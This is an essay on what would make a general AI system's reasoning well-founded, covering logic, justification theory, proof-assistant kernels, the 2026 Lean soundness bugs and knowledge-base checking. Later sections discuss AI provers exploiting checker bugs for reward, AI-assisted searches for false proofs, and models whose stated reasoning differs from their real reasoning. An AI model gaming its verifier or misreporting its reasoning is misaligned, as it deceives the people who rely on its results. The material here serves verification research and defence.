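# Well-Founded AGI: Criteria for Trusting a General System's Reasoning

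## What does it mean for a reasoning system to be well-founded?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can reason about as wide a range of subjects as people can. A well-founded AGI would be one whose conclusions rest on grounds that someone can trace and check. The phrase has no agreed technical definition, but older disciplines already cover most of what it suggests. Mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers each use "well-founded" in an exact sense, and logicians and software engineers have methods for checking rules, stored facts and programs. It is harder to say how far those methods apply to a system that can reason about almost anything. The question matters in practice because a person who cannot redo a system's reasoning needs some other basis for deciding whether to believe the result.

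A system's ability is separate from whether its reasoning is well-founded. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), for example, measures AI systems against a well-educated adult in ten cognitive domains, including reasoning, memory and perception. A system could do well in all ten while its users still had no way to tell a well-supported answer from a lucky one.

### The parts of a reasoning system

A reasoning system draws conclusions from premises, the statements a reasoning step starts from. It may use explicit rules or a procedure learned from data. In *Reasoning System and Logic*, a set of Temple University notes for a course on AGI, the computer scientist Pei Wang divides a system that uses explicit rules into logic and control. The logic consists of a language, a semantic theory that gives the language's sentences their meaning, and a set of inference rules, each of which permits a conclusion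 from premises of a given form. The control part consists of a memory structure and a mechanism for choosing what to work on next.

A working program of this kind has a knowledge base, which holds the stored facts and subject-matter rules. In each cycle, the control module picks premises from the knowledge base, an inference engine applies a rule to them, and the conclusion goes back into the knowledge base, where later cycles can use it as a premise. A false conclusion from an early cycle can therefore become the ground for hundreds of later ones, and unless the program records where each statement came from, the false conclusion is indistinguishable from the facts that the builders entered.

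Logicians have four words for the ways in which such a system can be in order:

- A step is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. "Every spider has eight legs; this animal is a spider; so it has eight legs" is valid. "Every spider has eight legs; this animal has eight legs; so it is a spider" is invalid, because the animal may be a scorpion.
- A rule is *sound* if it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Modus ponens, the rule that takes "if p then q" and "p" to "q", is sound. The rule that takes "if p then q" and "q" to "p" is unsound: rain wets the street, but so does a street-cleaning truck.
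- A body of statements is *consistent* if it does not imply both a statement and its negation. "All birds fly", "this penguin is a bird" and "this penguin does not fly" are inconsistent together.
- A set of rules is *complete* if it can derive everything that follows from the premises. Modus ponens alone is incomplete, since "if p then q" and "not q" imply "not p", and modus ponens never gets there. (Logicians also call a theory complete when it settles every statement in its language, which is a different property.)

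A system can easily have some of these properties without others. A program that never concludes anything is sound. A single stored contradiction ruins a system even if all its rules are sound in the classical sense, because the system can then derive every statement in the language. From p it can infer "p or q" for any q, and from "p or q" together with "not p" it can infer q.

Wang doubts that mathematical logic is the right model for a general system. The Temple University notes list what it handles badly: uncertainty, conclusions that new information overturns, induction and analogy, the weighing of evidence, relevance, and the amount of computation required. Wang's explanation is that mathematicians developed this logic as a foundation for mathematics, so it fits highly idealized situations. Wang's remedy is to rebuild logic on different principles throughout. One can accept the list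 without accepting the remedy, and the list is enough to show that validity cannot be the only standard. A general system will have to make diagnoses, and a good medical diagnosis goes beyond what the symptoms strictly imply.

### Three uses of "well-founded"

In mathematics, a relation is well-founded if it has no infinite descending chain. "Less than" is well-founded on the natural numbers, because any descent from 1,000 must stop within a thousand steps. It is not well-founded on the positive fractions, since 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on descends forever. A relation that contains a circle is not well-founded either, because if a lies below b and b lies below a, the chain a, b, a, b can continue forever. If "lies below" means "is a reason for", then a structure of reasons is well-founded when nobody who keeps asking "why?" can go on forever or return to where they started.

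Computer scientists apply the idea to reason maintenance systems (also called truth maintenance systems), programs that record the reasons for each belief so they can withdraw it when those reasons no longer hold. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) gives the formal version. A reason is a triple (I, O, c), which means "hold c if you hold everything in list I and nothing in list O." Given the reasons, a set of beliefs is legal if it meets two requirements. First, it contains the conclusion of every reason whose conditions it satisfies. Second, each belief in the set ends a finite sequence in which every item follows from a reason whose list I beliefs all appear earlier in the sequence and whose list O beliefs are all absent from the set.

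A small case shows why the definition needs both conditions. Take one fact and three rules:

- c is a fact
- c gives d
- a gives b
- b gives a

The process starts with no conclusions. The fact c has no premises, so it is added first, and d follows from c. The process then stops at {c, d}, because b can be added only after a, and a only after b. The larger set {a, b, c, d} also satisfies every rule. Each member is either a fact or the conclusion of a rule whose premise is in the set, so a program that checked members one at a time would accept them all. But the members cannot be ordered so that every premise comes before its conclusion, because whichever of a and b comes first depends on the other. So d has well-founded support, through the sequence c, d, while a and b support only each other.

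Let F(X) be the set of everything that the fact and the rules yield from a set X. The equation F(X) = X has exactly two solutions, {c, d} and {a, b, c, d}. Applying F repeatedly, starting from the empty set, gives {c} and then {c, d}, the smaller solution.

The smaller solution is also the safe one, as a short proof by induction shows. Suppose the starting facts are true and the rules are sound. Then the first item in a supporting sequence is true, and each later item follows by a sound rule from items already shown to be true, so the last item is true. The proof doesn't apply to a and b because there is no first item to start from. They could both be false even though the rules "a gives b" and "b gives a" never lead from a truth to a falsehood. In that case, {a, b, c, d} would contain two false statements that could not be detected by checking each step separately.

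Suppose a program can infer a from b and b from a. These rules alone don't justify believing either claim, though a may still be true. If an observer reports a, the program records it as a fact and infers b. If the observer then withdraws the report, a program that traces non-circular support drops both claims. A program that accepts circular support keeps each because of the other, so the mistake remains after the observer has corrected it.

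The test has limits, some of which Doyle points out. Reasons with a non-empty list O work as defaults, and defaults can conflict. For example, "assume a unless you hold b" and "assume b unless you hold a" have two legal outcomes, one with a and one with b, each free of circles. (The well-founded semantics, a related method in logic programming, marks both a and b as unknown.) Many discussions credit reason maintenance with keeping beliefs consistent, which Doyle calls a misrepresentation. Its basic operations concern only whether beliefs fit the recorded reasons. Any statement can also enter as a premise, through a reason with two empty lists, so the test treats a falsehood that someone typed in the same as a measured fact.

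Philosophers use "well-founded" in a more demanding sense. In *Evidentialism*, Feldman and Conee (1985) hold that a belief is justified for a person when it fits the evidence the person has. In their example, Alfred has good grounds for p and for "if p then q", and he believes q. However, he distrusts modus ponens and believes q because he likes the sound of the sentence. His belief is justified on their account, because his evidence supports q, but something is plainly wrong with the way he holds it. Feldman and Conee therefore call a justified belief well-founded only if the person bases it on evidence that he has and that the belief fits, and has no larger body of evidence that the belief doesn't fit.

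The clause about larger bodies of evidence rules out selective use of what one knows. Feldman and Conee give an example, though for another purpose. One evening Jones sees a bright disk-shaped object outside the window and manages to believe that it is a flying saucer, although he clearly remembers giving his daughter a luminous frisbee. What he sees might give that belief some support if taken alone, but not when combined with what he remembers.

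Feldman and Conee's main opponents are reliabilists, who hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs. This is the natural view for anyone who judges AI systems by their test scores. Feldman and Conee answer with Laurence BonJour's example of a clairvoyant who is right about where the President is but has no evidence for the belief or for the clairvoyance. They grant that such a belief may be objectively probable but deny that it is well-founded. They also ask which process the reliabilist means to count. Jones's belief came from eyesight, which is reliable, but it also came from eyesight at night with obvious counter-evidence ignored, which is unreliable. Test scores raise the same difficulty, because a system's accuracy depends on the class of questions used to measure it.

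Track records can still be evidence in the clairvoyant example. An onlooker who had watched the clairvoyant succeed a thousand times might reasonably believe what the clairvoyant had no reason to believe. A user can be in the same position with an AI system. The user's trust would then be well-founded even though the system's own conclusion was not, which is tolerable as long as new questions resemble the old ones.

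### Where the reasons stop

Feldman and Conee's definition, unlike Doyle's, leaves open how a body of evidence must be structured. That question leads to the regress of reasons, one of the oldest problems in the theory of knowledge. If one belief rests on another, what does the second rest on? In *The Structure of Justification*, Hasan sets out the possibilities. The chain of reasons may go on without end, return to its starting belief, or stop at either an unjustified belief or a "basic" belief, one whose justification does not depend on other beliefs.

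Foundationalists hold that a chain of reasons justifies a belief only if it ends in basic beliefs, and they usually argue for this by ruling out the alternatives. If a chain could end in an unjustified belief, justification would be too easy. Hasan gives the example of a man who concludes that aliens have abducted him because he is over six feet tall and they have abducted everyone over that height. His inference is valid, but it doesn't justify his conclusion because he has no justification for believing the claim about the abductions. A circular chain uses a belief to support itself. A few philosophers, called infinitists, defend endless chains by arguing that a person needs only to have further reasons available, not to go through them all. Hasan objects that adding beliefs, even infinitely many, brings one no closer to the truth if each needs support as much as the last. A language model,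 a program that produces text by learned prediction, illustrates the objection. It can keep answering "why?" with new and relevant sentences without drawing on anything beyond its training.

Many foundationalists think that rules of inference need support as much as premises do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* says that a person who infers P from E needs justification both for E and for the belief that E makes P probable. Predicting Fred's death from a mere hunch that he has cancer violates the first clause, and predicting it from a short line on his palm violates the second, even if the line really is short. Critics reply that the second clause rests on a confusion between having a justified belief and being able to show that one has it. The two are easy to separate in a machine, because an inference engine can apply modus ponens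 correctly without storing any statement that modus ponens is sound. But a person who vouches for the engine does need that statement, and grounds for it.

Coherentists reject the idea that justification runs in a chain from one belief to the next. On their view, as Erik Olsson explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, justification belongs primarily to a whole system of beliefs, and a single belief is justified by fitting into that system. Olsson gives three statements about a robbery: John was at the scene, John owns a gun of the type used, and John paid a large sum into the bank the next day. None follows from the other two, but each is more probable given the others. BonJour, who defended a theory of this kind in 1985, counted consistency, probabilistic consistency and inferential links in a system's favour, and isolated subsystems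 and unexplained anomalies against it.

The standard objection to coherentism is that a system of beliefs can be coherent and still have nothing to do with the world. For any coherent system, there may be another that is equally coherent and contradicts it. In the example of a and b, one can add both a and b to {c, d}, or add the negations of both, and either result is consistent and obeys every rule. Mutual support therefore gives no reason to prefer one result to the other. Most coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience, which is why other philosophers often classify them as weak foundationalists.

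A foundationalist would check a system by tracing the reasons for a conclusion back to the statements where they end, then examining those statements. A coherentist would examine the stored beliefs together, looking for contradictions, groups of beliefs unconnected to the rest, and things left unexplained. Both checks are needed. A knowledge base can trace every statement to a named source even when two of the sources contradict each other, and a consistent set of statements can still be untrue, as in a novel.

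In AI the two approaches have been closer than the philosophy suggests. Peter Gärdenfors, a leading coherence theorist, objected that recording reasons takes too much computation and that people seldom remember their reasons anyway. Doyle replied that the coherentist alternative, a ranking of beliefs by how firmly one should hold on to them, takes at least as much computation to update if it carries enough information to recover the reasons. He added that recording reasons is the most direct way to build a program that seeks coherence. The psychological objection has little force for a system that outsiders mean to check, because a machine need not forget its reasons as people do.

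### Published criteria and what they leave out

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the fullest of several lists of what a trustworthy general system needs. Lenat and Marcus wrote it with Cyc in mind, a system that reasons from a large hand-built knowledge base. The list has 16 desiderata. Some are kinds of reasoning: deduction, induction, analogy, and abduction, which is inference to the best explanation. Others concern language and perspective: theory of mind (a model of what other people know and want), fluency with "every" and "some", fluency with "believes" and "hopes", and sensitivity to context. The rest are explanation, defeasibility (the ability to revise conclusions when new information arrives), the weighing of arguments for and against, knowledge about one's own knowledge, explicit ethics, sufficient speed, sufficient skill with language and the physical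 world, and broad and deep knowledge.

Explanation is the first of the 16 items on Lenat and Marcus's list and the closest to well-founded support. Repeated "why?" questions should lead to more fundamental knowledge until they reach first principles and given truths, and each piece of knowledge used should have a known source. Lenat and Marcus say this is a higher standard than people usually apply to one another. They also want a system to have an accurate picture of what it does and does not know, and to present wild guesses differently from well-supported claims.

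Much of the list nevertheless describes abilities. They define deduction as the ability to make the deductions that people make, as deeply as people generally make them, but a system could do that and also make invalid steps. They require a system to notice blatant contradictions, which is much weaker than requiring consistency. They also set no test for whether the reasoning a system reports is the reasoning it used. This omission is harmless in a program like Cyc, where the recorded derivation is how the program reached its answer, but a language model's reported reasoning can differ from how it reached its answer.

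Nikooroo and Engel, in *Reasoning Systems as Structured Processes*, work at the opposite extreme of abstraction. They describe any reasoning system by five components: a set P of phenomena or problems, a set E of possible explanations, a map f from problems to explanations, a map g from explanations back to problems, and a set Π of principles. The scheme covers a theorem prover, in which Π contains axioms and inference rules, and equally a neural network, in which f is a learned function and Π is only implicit in the design and training. They then define three criteria:

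- *coherence*: g(f(p)) ≈ p, so that the explanation of a problem leads back, at least roughly, to the problem
- *soundness*: f(p) satisfies Π for every p
- *completeness*: every admissible p has an explanation that satisfies Π

Nikooroo and Engel's corresponding list of failures includes contradiction of the principles, problems without an admissible answer, repeated reasoning that never settles, fitting past cases too closely or too loosely, and "structural deadlock", in which a system keeps producing trivial output and appears to work. The scheme's gap is in Π, the system's own principles. Soundness means agreement with these principles, and nothing tests whether they are true. An almanac that assigned a different character to every birthday, and let the reader look up the birthday from the character, would be coherent, sound and complete by the scheme's definitions. Nikooroo and Engel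 also allow the principles to change over time, which they call principle drift. A system could then regain soundness by relaxing whatever principle it had just violated.

*Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) defines five levels of trustworthy AGI, each building on the one before: perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration. Trustworthy reasoning, the second level, has to be transparent, consistent and verifiable, with ways to check intermediate results. This description is sensible but includes no measurement or threshold. The paper places o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, at the second level because its reasoning process included some preliminary policy review and safety verification. Those features show that the model runs checks, but not how often the checks catch a bad step.

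Put together, the definitions and the gaps suggest a more specific set of requirements:

- The inference rules are sound, and someone has proved it.
- The statements in the knowledge base have known and credible sources, they do not contradict one another, and whatever the system derives from them has non-circular support.
- A formal statement means what the person who asked the question intended. A flawless proof of the wrong statement answers nothing, and none of the three published lists guards against it.
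- The reasons that a system states are the reasons that produced its answer. This is Alfred's case carried over to machines, and researchers on language models discuss it under the name of faithfulness.
- Where proof is out of reach, confidence fits the evidence. A system is calibrated if, for instance, about 80 per cent of the claims that it puts at 80 per cent turn out true.
- These properties persist when the system learns or changes, so that principle drift does not quietly undo them.

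### Answers, traces and systems

A certificate of trust could cover a single answer, the reasoning a system wrote down before giving that answer, or the system itself, and each requires different evidence.

Anyone can check some answers without knowing how they were produced. If a program outputs 83 and 97 as the factors of 8,051, multiplying them confirms the answer, whether the program found them by a sound method, a guess or a fault. The same is true of computer-checked proofs, provided that the checker is sound and the formal statement is the right one. But other answers, such as a diagnosis or a forecast of next year's harvest, are as hard to check as to find, and no quick calculation can confirm them.

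A reasoning trace, the series of steps that a language model writes down on its way to an answer, can be used as an argument for the answer or as evidence about how the model reasons, and the two uses are easy to confuse. The quality of an argument depends only on its premises and steps. If Alfred had recited the modus ponens argument for q when someone asked, a listener could have checked it and accepted q, even though Alfred was really moved by the sound of a sentence. But the recitation would have misled the listener about how Alfred reasons, and they would have expected good reasoning from him on the next question. A trace therefore has to be faithful if the user wants to predict the system's behaviour, but not if the user only wants to settle one conclusion.

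Certifying a system means vouching for answers that nobody has seen yet. Past correct answers cannot guarantee these, because someone must first decide which questions count as the same kind, a problem that also troubled the reliabilists. The induction from true premises by sound rules does cover every future conclusion, but only for systems with explicit rules, and only while every premise remains true. Some properties of programs are undecidable, meaning that no single procedure gives the right verdict for every program. Calibration is also a property of systems or of long runs of answers, since a single claim made with 80 per cent confidence turns out either true or false. A certificate for a system covers only the version its issuer examined, so it does not extend to the next software update, whereas a correct factorisation of 8,051 remains correct.

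## Can the rules of inference be proved sound?

For a rule as simple as modus ponens, anyone can prove soundness by going through every possible case. Classical logic gives each statement one of two values, true or false, and counts "if p then q" as false only when p is true and q is false. Two statements therefore allow four cases:

| p | q | if p then q |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
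| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

Modus ponens starts from "p" and "if p then q". Both are true only in the first row, where q is also true, so the rule never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. A rule is unsound if even one row makes its premises true and its conclusion false. Affirming the consequent, which infers "p" from "if p then q" and "q", is unsound because of the third row. In the earlier example, this is the row in which a truck has wet the street and no rain has fallen.

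Rules about "every" and "some" can't be checked with a truth table, because they may range over infinitely many things, so logicians prove them sound by general argument. The step from "everything is F" to "a is F" is safe because a is one of those things. The step from "x is F" to "everything is F" is safe only if the proof has assumed nothing about x. Someone who begins "let x be an even number" can show that x is divisible by two, but not that every number is. A program that applies this rule without testing the condition is unsound, even if its programmers copied the rule correctly from a textbook. Several of the faults found in proof checkers in 2026 were missing tests of roughly this kind.

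If every rule is sound, the induction described earlier covers proofs of any length, because each line of a proof is either a premise or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules.

A soundness proof is circular in one respect. Reading the truth table takes inferences such as "if both premises are true, this is the first row; both are true; so this is the first row", which is itself modus ponens. The philosopher Susan Haack pointed out in 1976 that someone who habitually affirmed the consequent could defend that rule with a similarly circular argument. A soundness proof will not persuade a person who doubts all logic. But it does let someone who already trusts a few familiar rules extend that trust to a long list of others, and writing it out tends to expose conditions that the author of a rule forgot.

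### A small checker for a large prover

A proof in a mathematics journal leaves out most of its steps, and referees can miss a faulty one. A proof assistant is a program that works with proofs in which every step is explicit. Its proof kernel is the small part that applies the rules of inference and that users have to trust. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, credits this design to Robin Milner, who created the programming language ML to support it. In Milner's design, only the kernel can create a theorem, so a fault elsewhere in the program cannot produce a false one.

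Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura began in 2013, also stores each proof as an object that other programs can check. A proof goes through four stages:

1. Someone writes the statement in Lean's formal language.
2. A prover looks for a proof. It can be a person, a search program or a language model, and it can use any method, including guesswork.
3. The prover hands over a complete proof object.
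4. The kernel goes through the object step by step and accepts or rejects it.

If the kernel is sound, a prover that makes mistakes wastes time but cannot get a false theorem accepted, regardless of the prover's size, training or honesty. The kernel of HOL Light, an older proof assistant, has about 400 lines of code, which a person can read in an afternoon, but nobody can read a large language model that way.

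A Lean file can contain metaprograms, which run while Lean reads the file and help generate proofs, and a malicious one can interfere with a kernel running in the same process. People who check untrusted files therefore use a tool called comparator. It replays the proof through the kernel separately, and checks that the theorem matches a trusted reference statement and that the proof uses no unexpected axioms.

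### The large proofs of 2026

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive integers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and mathematicians expected that a version complete enough for a computer to check would take years. Dozens of agents running Anthropic's language model Claude produced one in eleven days, from 7 to 17 August 2026, working in parallel and generating about six billion tokens (word fragments). Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the people involved occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics, and no Lean code beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. The proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines, more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs.

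The agents made many mistakes. On the last day, one approved a lemma after cancelling a map on the wrong side of an equation, and corrected itself only when another agent objected. In ordinary mathematics, such errors would be alarming in a project this large. If referees judged each of the 29,511 theorems independently, with a 99.99 per cent chance of being right each time, they would have about a 5 per cent chance of making no mistakes. A sound kernel keeps false lemmas out of the finished proof, although they can still delay the project.

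The agents worked on a platform called Prove2Me, which checked each theorem separately and assumed the statements it depended on. Those checks could not rule out a circle like the one between a and b in the earlier example, where every step passes but nothing supports the conclusion. One agent therefore told the team to say only that the theorem was proved on the platform until a recheck had also tested the dependencies for circles. The day after the last theorem was proved, the team recompiled everything outside the platform, and a day later it built the whole tree as a single Lean project. Comparator then replayed the proof, as did nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

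Not everyone can repeat such a check. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College London to formalize the same theorem, describes his attempt in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). His own machine ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for the proof until it compiled on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory that Anthropic lent him. A clean build on a machine of that size takes nearly six hours.

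The classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, is larger still. The original proof runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and ended with about 43.1 million lines of Lean. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, count 2.05 million declarations (individual definitions and theorems).

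This project also turned up errors in the published proof. Most were misprints, errors in tables or missing hypotheses, but Axiom lists 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where Cureton and colleagues found a problem in the published argument and used a different one. Specialists had relied on this literature for decades. Newer papers contain errors too. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, fewer than half of them with Lean code. Its researchers have since retracted three, all released without Lean code, because of a sign error.

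### Checking the kernel

All of this depends on the kernel, and there are three ways to check one. Its developers can test it, partly by keeping a collection of false proofs that it must reject. Other people can write independent kernels for the same logic and look for disagreements. A set of Lean slides argues for this method on the grounds that a disagreement can expose bugs that neither kernel would reveal alone. Finally, someone can prove mathematically that the kernel is sound.

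In 2006, John Harrison used HOL Light to attempt a proof that its own rules of inference are sound. He extended the truth-table method by interpreting each type in the logic as a set and each term as a member of a set, then showed that every primitive rule preserves truth under this interpretation. Proving the whole logic sound within itself would also prove it consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules that out for any consistent system of this strength.

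Harrison got round the obstacle by changing the axioms in two ways. First, he removed the axiom of infinity (that an infinite set exists) and used ordinary HOL Light to prove the weakened logic sound. Then he restored that axiom, added a stronger axiom that a much larger set exists, and used the strengthened system to prove ordinary HOL Light sound. He needed the larger set because the interpretation must have room for every type that ordinary HOL Light can describe. In both cases, the system proved sound is weaker than the one used to prove it, so a sceptic can always question whether the stronger system is sound.

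In practice that is less of a worry than it sounds, since few people who use a proof assistant suspect that set theory is inconsistent. They worry about programming errors, which a proof of this kind can find. A faulty kernel might wrongly accept a proof of its own soundness, but only if the proof ran into the fault. Harrison's proof left out the mechanism for introducing definitions, and it dealt with a detailed model of the program, not the program itself. Later researchers closed both gaps, and in 2022 they published Candle, a version of HOL Light with a soundness proof that extends to the machine code.

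Lean has a richer logic and a bigger kernel, so the work is harder. Mario Carneiro had already shown on paper that Lean's logic is consistent if standard set theory remains consistent when some additional large sets are assumed to exist. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes his project to write a Lean kernel in Lean and prove that it implements the logic correctly. It also notes that nobody had reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, over its release history.

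Carneiro's proof is still incomplete. De Moura (2026) explained in August, in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, that its consistency argument did not yet cover inductive types, which a user defines by listing the ways to build their members. A natural number, for example, is either zero or the successor of a natural number. The omission mattered because the official kernel had a serious fault in its handling of inductive types, and Lean4Lean had copied it.

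### The faults of 2026

Proof assistants have a statement called False, which should have no proof. A proof of False makes every other statement provable, so people look for soundness bugs by trying to prove it. In March 2026 Tristan Stérin had the language model Claude Opus 4.6 search several proof checkers. It found seven proofs of False in Rocq (a proof assistant formerly called Coq) and others in independent Lean checkers, but none in the official Lean kernel. VulnCheck, which keeps public records of software vulnerabilities, credits Stérin and Jonathan Brossard with finding a flaw in Rocq's test for recursive definitions that affects versions before 9.2.0.

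The official Lean kernel's clean result lasted until 25 July, when Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. The official kernel accepted Kumar's proof that some number never reaches 1, and so did a week-old copy of nanoda. The file contained no marked gaps.

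On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan showed that the proof was worthless by reducing it to a short proof of False, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report. The bug was in how the kernel handles inductive types nested inside other types. The kernel builds an auxiliary type for each one and drops any parameter that the definition never uses, so it never checked what a user had put in that parameter. De Moura calls this an error in the program, not the logic, because Lean's rules do require the check.

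More faults followed as people went looking, often with AI models. Lean 4.33.0, released on 10 August, made twelve changes to the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) identifies five of them as fixes for soundness bugs, including the Collatz one, and a sixth as a possible fix. Two of the five bugs could deceive people who relied on comparator alone. The main cases from July to September show how varied the errors were:

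| Release or report | What went wrong | What still guarded against it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | The kernel did not test one kind of declaration for stray variables | Comparator |
| 28 July | Unused parameters of nested types escaped checking | An up-to-date nanoda |
| 21 August | Stored results made the answer to "are these equal?" depend on earlier questions | Nanoda |
| 21 August | A test for whether a term was a proposition returned "no" when it should have stopped with an error | Probably Lean4Lean; nanoda had the same fault |
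| 21 August | A counter overflowed and corrupted memory | Kernels that do not use Lean's runtime, such as nanoda |
| 9 September | The compiled version of a text function disagreed with its logical definition | The list of axioms that the proof used |

Patrick Hulin found the first of these with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). Exploiting it required a malicious metaprogram in the same process as the kernel, where such programs could already cheat in cruder ways. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found the fault with stored results while using the company's internal models. An OpenAI agent then used that fault to build two different false proofs, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026).

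The September fault lay outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a few lines of code that Lean marked as a correct proof of the theorem. The code used an option that lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code, so users must also trust the compiler. Lean listed that option as an extra axiom beside its three standard ones, so a reader who asked for the list would have seen something unusual. Anthropic's Fermat proof uses only the three standard axioms.

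### How much a second checker adds

Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, took the Collatz episode as evidence against stored proof objects. He wrote on 30 July that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He compared the practice to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find after a breakdown that the spare doesn't work either. A partial answer came three weeks later, when nanoda rejected both of the false proofs that OpenAI's agent had built on the stored-results fault. But OpenAI had found that fault by looking for it, so the result showed only that nanoda would have raised an alarm.

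Paulson also complained that systems like Lean put too much into the kernel. The 2026 record supports him, since several of the faults were in the handling of inductive types, which HOL Light and Isabelle build from simpler principles outside their kernels. But a small kernel doesn't guarantee soundness, and Paulson mentions that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too.

How much a second checker helps depends on where the false proof comes from. A prover's honest mistake gets through only if both checkers have a fault at that step, which should be rare. A prover that searches for faults can design its proof around them. It needs a fault in each checker and a way to use both in one file. The Collatz file used two unrelated bugs. The official kernel failed to inspect one expression, so that expression could hold something that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. The Lean Language Reference's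 *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the nature of the kernel bug made such a combination possible, and advises people who may face malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

So multiplying failure rates would be a mistake. If two checkers each wrongly accepted one false proof in a million, independently, both would accept only one in a trillion. That figure holds only if the proofs arrive at random, but an adversary chooses which proofs to submit. Independence is also doubtful when programmers follow the same reference design. Lean4Lean ported its treatment of inductive types from the official kernel and inherited the Collatz bug, while nanoda, though written separately in another language, had the same faulty test for propositions.

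An AI prover that is rewarded whenever a checker accepts its proof has as much incentive to exploit a bug in the checker as to prove the theorem. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, considers this danger theoretical so far. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), he reports that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone asked it to. That is some reassurance about the large proofs of 2026, but rechecking them with repaired kernels is a stronger test. Anthropic's team finished its first full rebuild of the Fermat proof about two days before the 21 August release repaired the kernel again. Anyone with a large enough machine can run the repaired kernels on the same files, and a proof that had depended on one of the repaired faults would now fail.

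Breitner's own response was a kernel with a soundness proof. Claude wrote both the kernel, called con-leche, and the proof under his close supervision, and Lean has included con-leche since version 4.35. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) states that every collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning an interpretation under which everything in the collection is true. False is not true under any interpretation, so con-leche can never accept a proof of it. A kernel that rejected everything would also have this property, but con-leche accepts all of Mathlib, which it checks in about 100 seconds.

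The proof of con-leche assumes that the set theory is consistent and relies on the official Lean kernel, which checked it. It doesn't cover the compiler and runtime that turn con-leche into a working program, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used a verification tool to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. Lean's compiler and Rust's are unlikely to share an error, so running both kernels covers much of what the proof leaves out. This is a better use of a second checker than hoping that two unproved programs fail in different places. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, people who wanted to check it turned to con-leche.

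By December, 36 checkers were competing in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site for comparing them. For a sceptical reader, the number matters less than whether the checkers are current and how they were built. It is very hard to doubt a proof on logical grounds if it has passed con-leche, con-ron and an up-to-date nanoda, and someone has read its list of axioms.

### What a sound kernel leaves open

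A proof about a program covers only what its theorem mentions. AI agents have translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, published on kirancodes.me, describes how a programmer ran a verified version of zlib on many unusual inputs and found a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes past the end of its memory. The error was in the Lean runtime, which the proof did not cover.

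A kernel also cannot check whether the formal statement is the one people intended, and it can only check reasoning that someone has put into formal steps. The Fermat agents could build on Mathlib, which has precise definitions for much of the mathematics they needed. A doctor who infers pneumonia from a cough, a fever and a shadow on an X-ray has no comparable library, and those findings do not logically guarantee the diagnosis anyway. Most of what people ask a general system is more like diagnosis than like proving Fermat's Last Theorem.

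A kernel also cannot check whether premises are true. The man who believed that aliens had abducted everyone over six feet tall, and that he was over six feet tall, validly concluded that they had abducted him. If he entered those two beliefs as axioms, con-leche would correctly accept the proof, because it checks only whether a conclusion follows.

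## Can the knowledge base be checked?

A program can find many faults in a knowledge base without knowing anything about its subject. It can notice that two rules clash or that a rule can never apply, but it cannot notice that a rule is false. Suppose a blood bank advises donors with these five rules:

1. A healthy adult may donate.
2. A healthy, registered adult may donate.
3. Anyone with a recent tattoo must wait.
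4. Anyone who has passed screening has clearance.
5. Anyone who has clearance has passed screening.

Donors can tell the system whether they are adults, healthy, registered and recently tattooed. The system can answer "may donate" or "must wait". Even this small rule base has seven faults:

| Fault | Where it occurs |
|---|---|
| Contradiction | By rule 1 a healthy adult with a recent tattoo may donate; by rule 3 the same person must wait |
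| Redundancy | Rule 1 already covers everyone whom rule 2 covers |
| Circularity | Rules 4 and 5 each depend on the other |
| Unreachable rules | Rules 4 and 5 never apply, because donors cannot enter "screening" or "clearance" and no other rule concludes either |
| Gap | A healthy sixteen-year-old without a tattoo gets no answer |
| No source | Nothing shows who laid down any of the rules |
| No date | If the blood bank changes its policy on tattoos, nothing marks rule 3 as out of date |

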